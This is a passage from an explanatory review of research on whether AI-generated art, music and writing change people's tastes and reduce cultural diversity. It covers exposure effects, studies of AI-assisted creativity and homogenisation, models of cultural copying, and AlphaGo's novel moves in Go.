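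Studies involving real payments disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann's customers spent their own earnings on games and ignored who or what had made them, while disclosure lowered what Friedrichsen's listeners would pay for songs. Besides the difference in medium, one likely reason is that all of the games involved AI, whereas some of the songs were made by humans. Labels that distinguish AI-assisted from AI-generated works may matter less to buyers than labels that identify works made without AI. Opinion surveys alone can mislead about the effect of labels, since the preference stated by 88 per cent in Dayton's study disappeared from ratings within a minute of listening.

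Forced choices are most relevant where people see works side by side, as in a stock image search. There, a label that changes liking only slightly can still decide which of two similarly liked works a person picks. On an automatic playlist, people hear one song at a time, and each song only has to be good enough not to skip, so a small penalty from a label may have no visible effect.

If labelling is voluntary, an unlabelled work may still be AI-generated, so human authors can also come under suspicion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written texts less when they believe they are seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Audience reports would probably miss the most popular unlabelled AI works, because Chen's results suggest that people are least likely to suspect the works they like best.

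### From a first encounter to a taste

Every preference in these experiments came from a first or nearly first encounter, so none of them shows a lasting taste. Conlon and Schwardmann's customers played each game for about a minute and saw at most four, about one of which was AI-designed, so the experiment couldn't measure how they would respond to a tenth game from the same prompt. If each similar game lowered a customer's next offer by one cent, the AI's 10-cent lead would be gone by the eleventh game. But people might instead grow fonder of a familiar style.

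Judging a work in a minute also favours qualities that people notice quickly, such as polish and a striking idea. Whether a game stays interesting for a month, or a song still pleases on its fiftieth play, depends partly on qualities that take longer to notice. Friedrichsen and colleagues and the Dayton researchers asked whether people intended to listen again, which doesn't show whether they would. Even within a single session, people in the Dayton study enjoyed the song but were reluctant to return to it.

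The effect of an AI label could also change over time. Someone who avoids AI-generated music in 2026 may stop noticing the label once it appears on half the songs in a search, or may become more attached to human musicians as their songs become harder to find.

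## Does exposure to AI-made works change what people like?

The nurse in the earlier example grew slightly fonder of smooth, close singing after a winter of AI-generated ballads. Psychologists, sociologists and economists have described several ways this could happen, though some theories predict that she would tire of such ballads or start to avoid them. Experiments show that AI output can change the words people use and the opinions they report. The experiments that come closest to testing whether it also changes what people like found no change, but they lasted only minutes.

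### Familiarity and boredom

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces, some many times and others rarely. People gave more favourable ratings to the ones they had seen more often, although they had learned nothing about them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. One explanation is that familiar things are easier to take in and people experience this ease as liking. Another is that people are a little wary of anything new, and the wariness fades when nothing bad happens.

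Repeated exposure has a modest effect on liking. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, cites meta-analyses that put the effect at 0.22 standard deviations for Chinese characters and 0.41 for polygons, while works of art seem resistant to it. Across 81 articles, liking rose over the first exposures, levelled off and then fell, probably because people got bored. This pattern appeared for things people look at but not for sounds, so it is a poor guide to how often someone can hear a song before tiring of it.

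A flood of AI-made culture mostly supplies works that each person encounters only once, which limits the effect of repeated exposure on taste. Someone who plays songs 15,000 times a year from a collection of 1,000 hears each one 15 times on average. With a collection of 5,000, the average falls to three. A flood could therefore leave people less familiar with any particular new song, while old favourites keep their advantage.

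Exposure would make people like AI-generated ballads more as a group only if hearing some of them made people like new ones more. That is plausible if the ballads sound alike, but boredom with the ones people had heard might then carry over to new ones too. If liking for the style peaked after 500 songs, someone who heard ten a day would pass the peak in under two months.

### Paintings in books and lecture halls

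Cutting (2003) looked for the mere exposure effect outside the laboratory, using Impressionist paintings. He took 66 pictures from the collection of the painter Gustave Caillebotte and matched each with a similar picture by the same artist. He and an assistant counted 4,232 appearances of these 132 pictures in 980 books from Cornell University's libraries. When students chose between the two pictures in each colour pair, they picked the more widely published one 57 per cent of the time, although they recognised fewer than 3 per cent of the pictures.

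Children aged six to nine picked the more often published painting only 51 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce. They had seen far less art than the adults, so the result fits the idea that exposure shaped the adults' preferences. But publishers may favour better paintings, and adults may recognise quality better than children do.

Cutting showed paintings at the start of 21 lectures in a psychology course to separate the effect of exposure from that of quality. Over the term, students saw each less published painting four times and the more published painting it was paired with once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. At the end, 116 students chose the more published painting 48 per cent of the time, nine percentage points less often than the earlier class. They had last seen the paintings at least 12 days before, so the effect lasted at least that long.

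The other group took the course two years earlier, and Cutting did not assign students to the groups at random, which weakens the comparison. Because the test reused the paintings from the lectures, it shows that people came to prefer those particular pictures, but not that they would have liked an unfamiliar Impressionist painting more than before.

All of Cutting's paintings were by respected artists. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) tested whether exposure would also make people like paintings the researchers considered bad, using works by Thomas Kinkade, an American known for painting glowing cottages. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, they followed the basic pattern of Cutting's experiment. Students liked the Kinkade paintings less after repeated exposure. A flood of poor works might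 therefore put people off them, perhaps because people notice more faults when they look again.

How widely this result applies depends on what counts as bad art, and three of the researchers chose the Kinkade paintings using their own judgment. They also considered paintings by another artist, Eloyan, but dropped them after coming to like them, because they expected to like bad paintings less over time. If a painting stops counting as bad whenever people come to like it, no experiment could show that exposure makes people like bad art.

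Smith ran the closest test with AI-made works, using 42 surrealist landscapes from DALL·E 2. People saw half of them three times, for about three seconds each, and then rated all 42. In the larger of two experiments, 303 people gave the repeated pictures an average of 3.13 out of 5 and the new ones 3.11. Smith estimated that repetition raised ratings by 0.04 standard deviations and could largely rule out an effect above 0.07, so a few quick viewings hardly changed how much people liked these pictures.

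Repetition may also affect people in ways that ratings of liking don't measure. In another of Smith's experiments, repetition didn't change how much people liked abstract paintings, but it lowered their average rating of how moving the paintings were from 3.19 to 2.96. A listener might likewise keep enjoying AI-generated ballads while finding them less and less moving.

Smith's null results would be more convincing if the method had reproduced the classic effect. Chinese characters usually produce it, but when Smith showed them five times, the gain was small and could have been due to chance. This test had only 36 students, but it leaves open the possibility that the online procedure was poor at producing the effect with any material. Three brief viewings are also very different from months of listening.

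### Learning what is typical

People learn what a ballad normally sounds like by hearing ballads, and they often prefer typical examples of a category. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* links this preference to language models, whose training on common continuations makes their writing competent, conventional and easy to follow.

In an experiment from the same paper, readers compared ten human-written winning entries from a competition with stories GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers generally enjoyed GPT-4o's stories more. Those who understood kitsch as sentimental or emotionally manipulative writing found GPT-4o's story the kitschier of the pair 85 per cent of the time. Conventional writing can evidently please people at first, but the experiment didn't test whether reading more of it changes what they look for in a story.

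Suppose the nurse's idea of a typical song is the average of everything she has heard. On a smoothness scale from 0 to 1, her first 100,000 plays average 0.4 and AI-generated ballads score 1. The table shows how one more year of 15,000 plays would change her average, and how the same year would change the average of a child with only 10,000 earlier plays. Songs not made by AI still average 0.4.

| Listener | AI-generated songs in the year | New average |
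|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65 | 0.4003 |
| Nurse | 7,500 | 0.44 |
| Child | 7,500 | 0.58 |

The first row uses the top of the range estimated from Deezer's data for someone who plays forty songs a day. At that level, the nurse's idea of a typical song hardly changes. Even if half of her music were AI-generated, her idea would change less than a quarter as much as the child's. Adults' ideas would change faster if recent songs counted for more than old ones, as they probably do in real memory.

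This mechanism also requires people to prefer whatever seems typical, and they don't always. Cutting asked 21 students how representative of Impressionism each painting was, and their answers did not predict which pictures other people preferred.

### Learning to listen

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed a different explanation in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They argued that people get better at enjoying music by listening to it, much as they get better at a sport by playing. Someone who has heard a hundred string quartets notices more in the next one and so enjoys it more.

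For example, the nurse might start out getting 12 units of enjoyment from an hour of folk and 10 from an hour of ballads. If every 100 hours spent on a genre adds one unit, 300 hours of ballads on automatic playlists would raise her enjoyment of ballads to 13. She would then choose ballads even when both were available. Stigler and Becker would say that she had gained skill and that her underlying preferences hadn't changed. But she now reliably likes ballads more than folk, so her taste has changed in the ordinary sense.

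The result depends on how much there is to learn. If AI-generated ballads are so easy to follow that 100 hours adds only a quarter of a unit, she would need to listen to them for 800 hours before they caught up with folk. They would then mainly take up time she could have spent on music that rewards practice. Generators might also help people develop unusual tastes. Someone curious about a style with only a dozen surviving recordings could make hundreds of new examples and learn to hear the differences between them.

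### Status and teenage years

People also pick up tastes from friends and from groups they admire. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu drew on surveys of more than 1,200 people in 1960s France for his book *Distinction* (1979). He found that taste in music and art varied with education and social class, and argued that people use their tastes to set themselves apart.

Music that anyone can make in seconds is a poor way to stand out. Bourdieu's theory would predict that people who care about status will turn to things that are harder to get, such as small concerts, unfamiliar instruments or musicians they know personally. Others would copy them, companies could train generators on the new style, and the first group would then move on. If so, a flood of AI music would speed up changes in fashion more than it would create lasting fondness for any one AI style.

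A shift in taste toward human-made work may not help human creators much if people can't identify that work. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 65 people, who gave lower ratings to images they had classified as computer-generated. But in Chen's own data, many of the people most hostile to AI art chose an AI-generated favourite that they thought a human had made. Concerts avoid this problem because the audience can see who is playing.

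The age at which people hear music may matter as much as how much of it they hear. In 1989 the marketing researchers Morris Holbrook and Robert Schindler played 108 people excerpts from 28 hits released between 1932 and 1986. Listeners tended to prefer songs that had been popular when they were about 24. In 2018 Seth Stephens-Davidowitz analyzed Spotify data and found that the most influential years were earlier, in the early to middle teens. Neither result proves that young people's tastes are unusually easy to shape, because people have also had decades to replay the songs of their youth.

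If taste forms mainly in the teenage years, a flood beginning in the mid-2020s would affect teenagers much more than their parents. The change would take a long time to show up in averages across all listeners, because each year adds only one new group of teenagers.

### Effects on speech, opinions and judgments of faces

There is better evidence that AI output changes language. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied words that ChatGPT strongly favours, such as "delve", in 737,083 hours of podcasts. They kept only unscripted conversations, because ChatGPT might have written the scripted ones. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words that had previously risen and fallen in the same way.

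In science and technology podcasts, people used "delve" about 44 per cent more than this estimate in months 13 to 18 after ChatGPT's release. The effect was smaller in education and business podcasts, and there was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, although the evidence was strong for only 13.

Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and later fell to 15 per cent below the estimate in science and technology podcasts. People may have dropped the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, as Bourdieu's theory would predict. But OpenAI also released a new free model at about that time, and its later models favoured the word less. Other words that ChatGPT favours, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common, perhaps because fewer people associate them with AI.

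Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether conversation with a chatbot could cause such changes. In it, 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two possible words for each object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. When asked which word they preferred, they chose the chatbot's 63 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected by chance.

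Writing assistants can also shift opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published an experiment in 2023 in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they later reported in a survey.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a language model. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took neither side. Heavy users were also more likely to say that their essay was less creative and didn't sound like them. But users chose how much to rely on the model, so people with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write.

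In a second test, Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise 86 student essays written before ChatGPT existed. The revisions changed the essays' meaning considerably, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. This design avoids the problem of people choosing how much to use the model, but it shows a change in the text and not in the writer's views, since someone can hand in a neutral essay and still hold a firm opinion.

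Repetition also affects belief. Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?* describes an experiment in which researchers led by Guy Grinfeld showed people real photographs and AI-generated images, some of them twice. People were more likely to think that a repeated image showed something real, whether or not it was AI-generated. The experiment measured credibility, and people can believe that a photograph is genuine without liking it.

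The strongest sign that AI images can change how people judge other things comes from a hiring experiment. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, had 570 people assess job applicants whose profiles included a photograph. One group saw some profiles with AI-generated faces, and the other saw the same profiles with ordinary photographs. Both groups also assessed the same twelve applicants with real faces. People who had seen the AI-generated faces recommended 72.5 per cent of these twelve for interview, compared with 77.4 per cent in the other group, and rated them less trustworthy.

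The researchers had picked AI-generated faces for their attractiveness, which earlier raters had scored at an average of 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the ordinary faces. The real applicants may have seemed worse by comparison. If music works the same way, a winter of polished ballads could make a rough folk recording sound amateurish, and the nurse's taste would shift even if she never grew fonder of the ballads. The experiment doesn't show whether beautiful human faces would have had the same effect, and it covered only one session and one kind of job.

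Experience with AI may also make people more willing to choose it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers asked about the next choice right after the conversation, so the shift might have been brief. A similar shift in music could make people less reluctant to replay or share AI-generated songs without changing which songs they enjoy.

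These experiments measured word choice, opinions, beliefs and judgments about people, but not aesthetic taste. They don't show whether exposure changes taste, since a person can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary and still dislike its poems.

### An experiment on lasting taste

None of these studies followed how much people liked AI-generated music, images or fiction over months of exposure, and none followed young children who watch AI-generated videos. A proper test would need a streaming service to assign people to different feeds at random for about six months. Someone who heard twenty songs a day would hear about 3,600 in that time. Four feeds would be enough to separate the main explanations:

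| Feed | AI-generated songs | Human-made songs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Normal variety |
| Low exposure | A quarter | Normal variety |
| High exposure | Half | Normal variety |
| Matched style | None | Half chosen to sound like the AI-generated songs, half normal variety |

The matched-style feed matters because AI-generated songs differ from other songs in smoothness, tempo and many other qualities. If listeners in the high-exposure and matched-style groups both came to prefer smoother music, the songs' style would be responsible rather than their origin. A change only in the high-exposure group would suggest that something particular to AI-generated music caused it.

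Including a low-exposure group would show whether more exposure always has more effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials in which a stronger treatment did not always have more effect. The trials included 3,534 people, some of whom spent four weeks using AI models designed to seek a relationship with them. People found moderately relationship-seeking models more appealing than strongly relationship-seeking ones. Their desire to keep using the models also became separate from how much they enjoyed them, so a music experiment should measure both.

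Before the feeds begin, everyone would rate unfamiliar, unlabelled songs, some human-made and some from generators that the feeds don't use. They would repeat the test after one, three and six months with new songs each time, unlike Cutting's students, who judged paintings they had seen in the lectures. Listeners would also spend a week choosing freely from the same large catalogue, to show what they seek out. A final test six months after the feeds end would show whether any change had lasted.

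The experiment would have to be large, because the effect could be small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

people. Adjusting for each person's first ratings would reduce this. If first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.7, the number falls by about half, to 800 per group or 3,200 in total. If a quarter of people drop out, the researchers would need to start with about 4,300. Teenagers would need a separate sample of the same size, because averaging them with adults could hide an effect. The results would also provide a realistic value for β, the number in Wei and colleagues' equations that sets how far taste moves towards a model's output.

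Deezer plans to add a switch that hides AI-generated music, and it could run a cheaper version of the experiment by turning the switch on for a random half of users. This would probably reveal little, because the average user hears so few AI-generated songs that hiding them would hardly change what they listen to.

It would be hard to justify deliberately showing young children more AI-generated videos. Researchers could instead recruit families whose children already watch many of these videos and give a random half of the families a filter that removes them. After several months, the researchers would show each child pairs of unfamiliar cartoons, one made by people and one by AI, and record which one the child chose to keep watching.

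## Will culture become less diverse?

AI-generated works can change what people make even if they don't change what people like, because songwriters, illustrators and novelists borrow from what they come across. In most experiments, people who use the same AI model produce more similar works than people who work alone. But culture as a whole need not become less diverse, because AI also makes it easier to try new things, and the loss of diversity is smaller when people use several models or rewrite what a model gives them.

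*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) separates three aspects of diversity: how many kinds of work a collection contains, how evenly the works are spread across those kinds, and how different the kinds are from each other. A collection of fifty kinds of ballad contains more kinds than a collection of a ballad, a fugue and a rap, but its kinds are more alike. The simplest theory of copying deals with the first two aspects, while most experiments measure how different the works are from each other.

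### Copying at random

Researchers who study cultural transmission, the passing on of works and habits by copying, learning and alteration, often start with a model called neutral copying, in which people have no preferences. Each of N people has one variant of something, such as a way of ending a song. In every round, each person copies the variant of someone picked at random from the previous round or, with probability *m*, invents one that nobody has used before.

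Variants die out when nobody happens to copy them, and inventions replace them. Let F be the chance that two people picked at random share a variant. They can share one only if neither has just invented something, which has a probability of (1 − *m*)². They then share a variant if they copied the same person, which has a probability of 1/N, or if they copied two people who already shared one. Once losses and inventions balance, F stays the same from round to round:

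$$F = (1-m)^2\left[\frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)F\right]$$

When *m* is small and N is large, the solution is close to

$$F \approx \frac{1}{1+2Nm}$$

With 1,000 people and an *m* of 0.001, an average of one person invents something each round, and the chance that two people share a variant is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. If the same 1,000 people copy so unevenly that two of them have a 1 in 100 chance of copying the same source, they behave like a population of 100. Researchers call this number the effective population size. The chance that two people share a variant rises to 1/(1 + 0.2), or five sixths.

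A little uneven copying can greatly reduce the effective population. If 95 of the 1,000 people copy one common source in each round, such as a popular chatbot's suggestion, and everyone else copies at random, the effective population falls to about 100. A few widely used models could therefore make a culture much less diverse even if most people never use them.

AI could also raise *m*. If AI tools make invention ten times as common, *m* becomes 0.01 and the chance of sharing a variant falls back to one third, even with an effective population of 100. Only the product of N and *m* matters, so diversity depends on whether invention grows faster than the number of sources shrinks. However, the formula assumes every invention is different, so *m* hardly rises if a thousand people ask one model for something new and get much the same answer.

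Any change would also take time to show. If the effective population falls from 1,000 to 100, the chance of sharing a variant takes about 58 rounds to rise halfway from one third to five sixths. If a round lasts a year, it would rise only from 33 to 35 per cent in the first three years. Small changes in the early years of a flood are therefore weak evidence that the eventual change will be small.

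### Copies that drift the same way

People copy selectively, for example by imitating people they admire or whatever the majority does. Researchers call this biased copying. A preference for the majority removes rare variants faster than random copying would, while a preference for unusual things protects them. These biases can operate without AI. In Gautheron's experiment, people who edited pictures by hand produced more similar results when they could see popularity counts.

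People also change what they copy, often in the same direction. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) contrasts this process, called cultural attraction, with theories in which people choose between variants. In experiments published in 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people retell a story from memory, each working from the previous person's version. The story became simpler and closer to what the tellers already knew because each person remembered it slightly wrong, not because anyone chose the simpler version over the original.

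Suppose that each time a song is copied, its smoothness moves 10 per cent of the way towards 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rough song at 0.2 rises to 0.26, then to about 0.31, and reaches 0.74 after 22 copies. A very smooth song at 1 falls to about 0.82 over the same 22 copies. If copyists also make random errors, the songs never become identical, but their spread settles at about 2.3 times the size of a typical error.

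If musicians in two isolated towns copy songs at random, each town loses variety, but the towns will probably end up with different songs. If attraction pulls both towns towards 0.8, their songs also become more like each other's. Even a weak attraction can have this effect. Guilbeault and colleagues describe experiments in which slight biases shared by many people predicted which categories a large group would settle on, even though its members thought quite differently from one another.

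Some attractors come from the physical world. Jansson's example is the major chord, whose notes are close to the natural overtones of a voice or violin string. Others come from what people have already learned. A generative model can act as another attractor because it tends to produce forms that were common in its training data, and training on preferences can narrow its output further. If musicians in both towns polish their songs with the same model, the songs in both towns shift toward the same forms.

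### Two models left alone

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two AI models in a loop with no people involved. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, made a picture from a written prompt. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and its description became the next prompt. Each run repeated this 100 times. The researchers did 700 runs, combining 100 starting prompts, chosen to be very different from one another, with seven settings for how random LLaVA's descriptions were.

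One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to persuade the public to accept a fragile peace deal. The pictures moved from what might be a politician to people reading in a library, then to a luxurious red room. Other runs also ended in generic scenes, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palaces and cities at night. The researchers call the result "visual elevator music". More randomness made the descriptions change more at each step, but the runs still ended in much the same kinds of scene.

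Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups. The evidence that the runs converged is much stronger than the evidence for exactly 12 end states. The number is rough because it comes from a rule of thumb for deciding when adding more groups stops helping. The same method mostly gave 15 to 20 groups when they applied it to each randomness setting separately, yet the full collection can't contain fewer distinct end states than one part of it does. Some groups are also broad, such as "sports and action imagery".

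The result held for other pairs of models too. The researchers combined four image generators with four description models and ran each pair 40 times, and the pictures again settled into clusters of similar scenes. The choice of description model explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from step to step, compared with only 0.2 per cent for the choice of image generator.

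The experiment shows that an unattended loop can lose its subject even though neither model learns anything. It doesn't show how much worse models are than people at this task, because it included no chain of people describing and painting the same scenes. Each step discarded everything except a description of 50 words or fewer, so some loss was unavoidable. The researchers considered longer descriptions, but their measure of similarity could not fairly compare texts of different lengths.

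It also provides little evidence about people who choose and edit. An illustrator who uses a generator can ask for several pictures, keep one, and go back to the original idea if the results drift. She can keep the prime minister from disappearing for long by putting him back into the prompt each time.

In *'Visual elevator music'* (2026), the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal nevertheless takes the loop as a warning about culture in general. He argues that software already summarises, captions, ranks and regenerates works millions of times a day, and that people increasingly choose from AI-generated options instead of starting from nothing. On this view, culture could begin to stagnate before anyone trains a model on AI output. Elgammal concedes that photography did not end painting, but argues that earlier technologies did not keep reshaping culture in this way. His argument depends on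 how much people's choices counteract the models' pull toward sameness, and experiments on people who work with AI are better evidence of that than the loop is.

### Better stories that resemble one another

The best-known early experiment is reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). In it, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI ideas.

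Access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1 per cent and ratings of usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9 per cent. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, while the highest scorers gained little. Doshi and Hauser then used a language model to turn each story into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and compared it with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, stories were 0.9 points more similar in the one-idea group and 0.7 points more similar in the five-idea group than in the group without AI.

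Those increases are larger than they sound, because the scores of the stories written without AI spanned only about 8 points. Someone reading a few stories might not notice the difference, but it could matter to a publisher with thousands of submissions. No writer has a reason to prevent the increase, because each one gets a better story by using AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, where choices that benefit each person make the group worse off.

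Later research has mostly found the same pattern. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined results from 28 studies. People working with AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than that of people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The diversity estimate comes from only six experiments in four studies, including Doshi and Hauser's, and falls to 0.66 without the most extreme result.

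The loss of diversity can be much larger when the task is narrow. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis of an experiment in which people designed a toy. An idea counted as unique if it didn't overlap with another idea in the set. Only 6 per cent of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of the ideas produced without it. In terms of the copying model, most of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were not new variants.

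Comparisons of AI output with human work also suggest that culture could become less diverse. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, in which human-written essays added two to eight times as much to the diversity of a collection as GPT-4's essays did.

### Several models, and many separate users

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) tested whether better models produce more diverse ideas. They compared students' ideas for products costing under $50 with ideas from nine models released between 2023 and early 2025. They gave each set of ideas a diversity score, where 0 means that all the ideas are the same and higher scores mean that they differ more.

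| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four models from different companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.585 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 0.495 |

Most later models did better than the first GPT-4, but newer models were not always better than older ones. The o3-mini model produced a strangely large number of desk organisers. When Terwiesch and colleagues pooled ideas from four companies' models, they found no statistically significant difference between the pool's score and the students'.

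These scores may overstate how diverse the results are when many people use one model. In the main test, each model wrote 100 ideas at a time, so it could avoid ideas already on its list. When the researchers instead asked for one idea in each of many separate sessions, diversity fell sharply. Separate sessions are closer to real use, where a thousand people might each ask a chatbot for a birthday song without seeing what it gave the others.

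The same research found ways to recover diversity. Asking the model to plan its ideas in steps helped, as did giving it random characters to imitate or random design constraints. In one of the most successful methods, people identified problems and the model proposed new solutions. Generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 also produced almost as wide a range as the students' ideas, although some kinds of idea were still rare. One model can therefore produce varied work for a patient user, but probably not for someone who takes its first suggestion.

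### When people rewrite, or have a reason to be different

In many experiments, participants have little reason to care whether their work resembles anyone else's. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) gave some participants a reason by promising them bonuses for originality, and promised others bonuses for technical quality. In one experiment, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote advertisements for a digital camera. Half the participants in each experiment could use a chatbot running on GPT-5 Mini as they liked.

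People changed the AI's text a great deal. The chatbot's first full drafts, many of which began with someone waking up, were on average 43 per cent more similar to one another than the final AI-assisted texts. In 19 of 28 comparisons, the final texts were still more alike than those of people who worked alone. Each text's similarity score depends on all the others in its group, so ordinary statistical tests would overstate the certainty of the results. Jo and Raghavan used a method that accounts for this.

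Rewarding originality made the AI-assisted advertisements more diverse on six of seven measures, but they were still less diverse than those written without AI. Stories also became more diverse, but this could have been due to chance. People rewarded for originality kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text. The story writers who copied least wrote stories about as diverse as those written without AI. People with more experience of AI copied more, so practice alone may not solve the problem.

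A professional writer competing for readers has a stronger reason to stand out than a participant in a 25-minute experiment. The illustrators on Pixiv who drew characters from more series after AI images arrived may have been trying to stand out. But a market can also reward similarity, for instance when romance readers want another book like the last one.

The effect on diversity also depends on which parts of the work AI does. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) divides creative work into having ideas, drafting and finishing. Participants wrote very short stories or proposed explanations for strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one. When AI supplied the ideas and people wrote the answers, the explanations were more diverse than those of people working alone, and the stories were only slightly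 less diverse. Diversity was lower in both tasks when people supplied the ideas and AI wrote the answers. Using a mixture of five models and many invented characters raised diversity in most arrangements.

Nguyen and colleagues also worked out how diversity changes as more people adopt AI. Let *x* be the share of people who use it, and pick two works at random. Both come from people without AI with probability (1 − *x*)², both come from AI users with probability *x*², and otherwise there is one of each. If $D_H$, $D_A$ and $D_{HA}$ are the average differences within those three kinds of pair, the diversity of the whole collection is

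$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_A + 2x(1-x)D_{HA}$$

Suppose two works made without AI differ by 0.6 on average, two AI-assisted works by 0.3, and a work of each kind by 0.7. Diversity, the average difference between any two works, is 0.6 when nobody uses AI. It rises to 0.62 when a fifth of people do, because their works add something different to the collection, then falls to about 0.58 when half of people use AI and to 0.3 when everyone does. Several of the curves in the study peaked in this way. Diversity could therefore rise modestly in the early years of AI and still fall a lot later.

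The researchers calculated these curves by mixing works that people had made separately, not by observing people as they adopted AI, so the curves leave out copying between people and any effort to avoid what had become common. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes another gap in this research, which has mostly kept a person in charge of the whole task. Newer systems can do most of the writing, and the more they do, the more the process resembles Hintze's unattended loop.

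### Why a useful habit could slow a culture down

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulated the long-term effects of two ways of using AI. Some simulated people use it as a complement, asking for advice but doing most of the work themselves. Others use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result.

In each generation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person they can find. They usually fall short by an amount α, and β sets how widely their results vary. Most learners end up worse than the person they copied, but a lucky few may do better, and the next generation learns from them. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. If all N people copy the same person, the best of them will on average differ from that person by

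$$-\alpha + \beta(\ln N + 0.577)$$

The table applies this to 1,000 people, with invented values of 7 for α and 1 for β. As in one of Zhong's examples, using AI as a complement reduces α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while using it as a substitute halves both.

| Use of AI | Average learner, compared with the previous best | New best, compared with the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.4 | +0.5 |
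| Complement | −5.1 | +1.5 |
| Substitute | −3.2 | +0.2 |

In the simulation, the average person does best by using AI as a substitute, but the group's best work improves most slowly when people use it this way, because fewer of them get unusual results. People tend to copy the habits of those with more skill, so using AI as a substitute spreads to everyone.

Zhong and colleagues then divided the population into groups. A group that used AI as a complement eventually overtook the others, and its habit could spread to them. This is group selection, where a habit spreads because it helps the group, even though a different habit would benefit each member sooner. This happened only when groups were quite isolated, with people doing more than about 90 per cent of their learning about AI habits within their own group. Musicians who watch the same online tutorials and use the same two or three generators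 are much less isolated than that.

The simulation assumes that AI reduces variation, so it doesn't test whether this is true. The researchers also acknowledge that the underlying model of culture lacks strong quantitative support. The results depend on the parameter values too. If copying is easy, with an α of 1, a group that uses no AI progresses fastest under the formula. The model also gives every work a single skill score that everyone agrees on, which suits boat-building better than songwriting.

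### New moves in Go

The strongest example of AI adding to human culture comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators at first suspected a mistake. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that AI can develop strategies "alien" to human culture. AlphaGo had learned partly by playing against itself, so it could find good moves that were rare or absent in human games.

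In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Professionals made better decisions after programs surpassed human players. They also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became better. Some may have come directly from studying the programs, but they were still new to human play.

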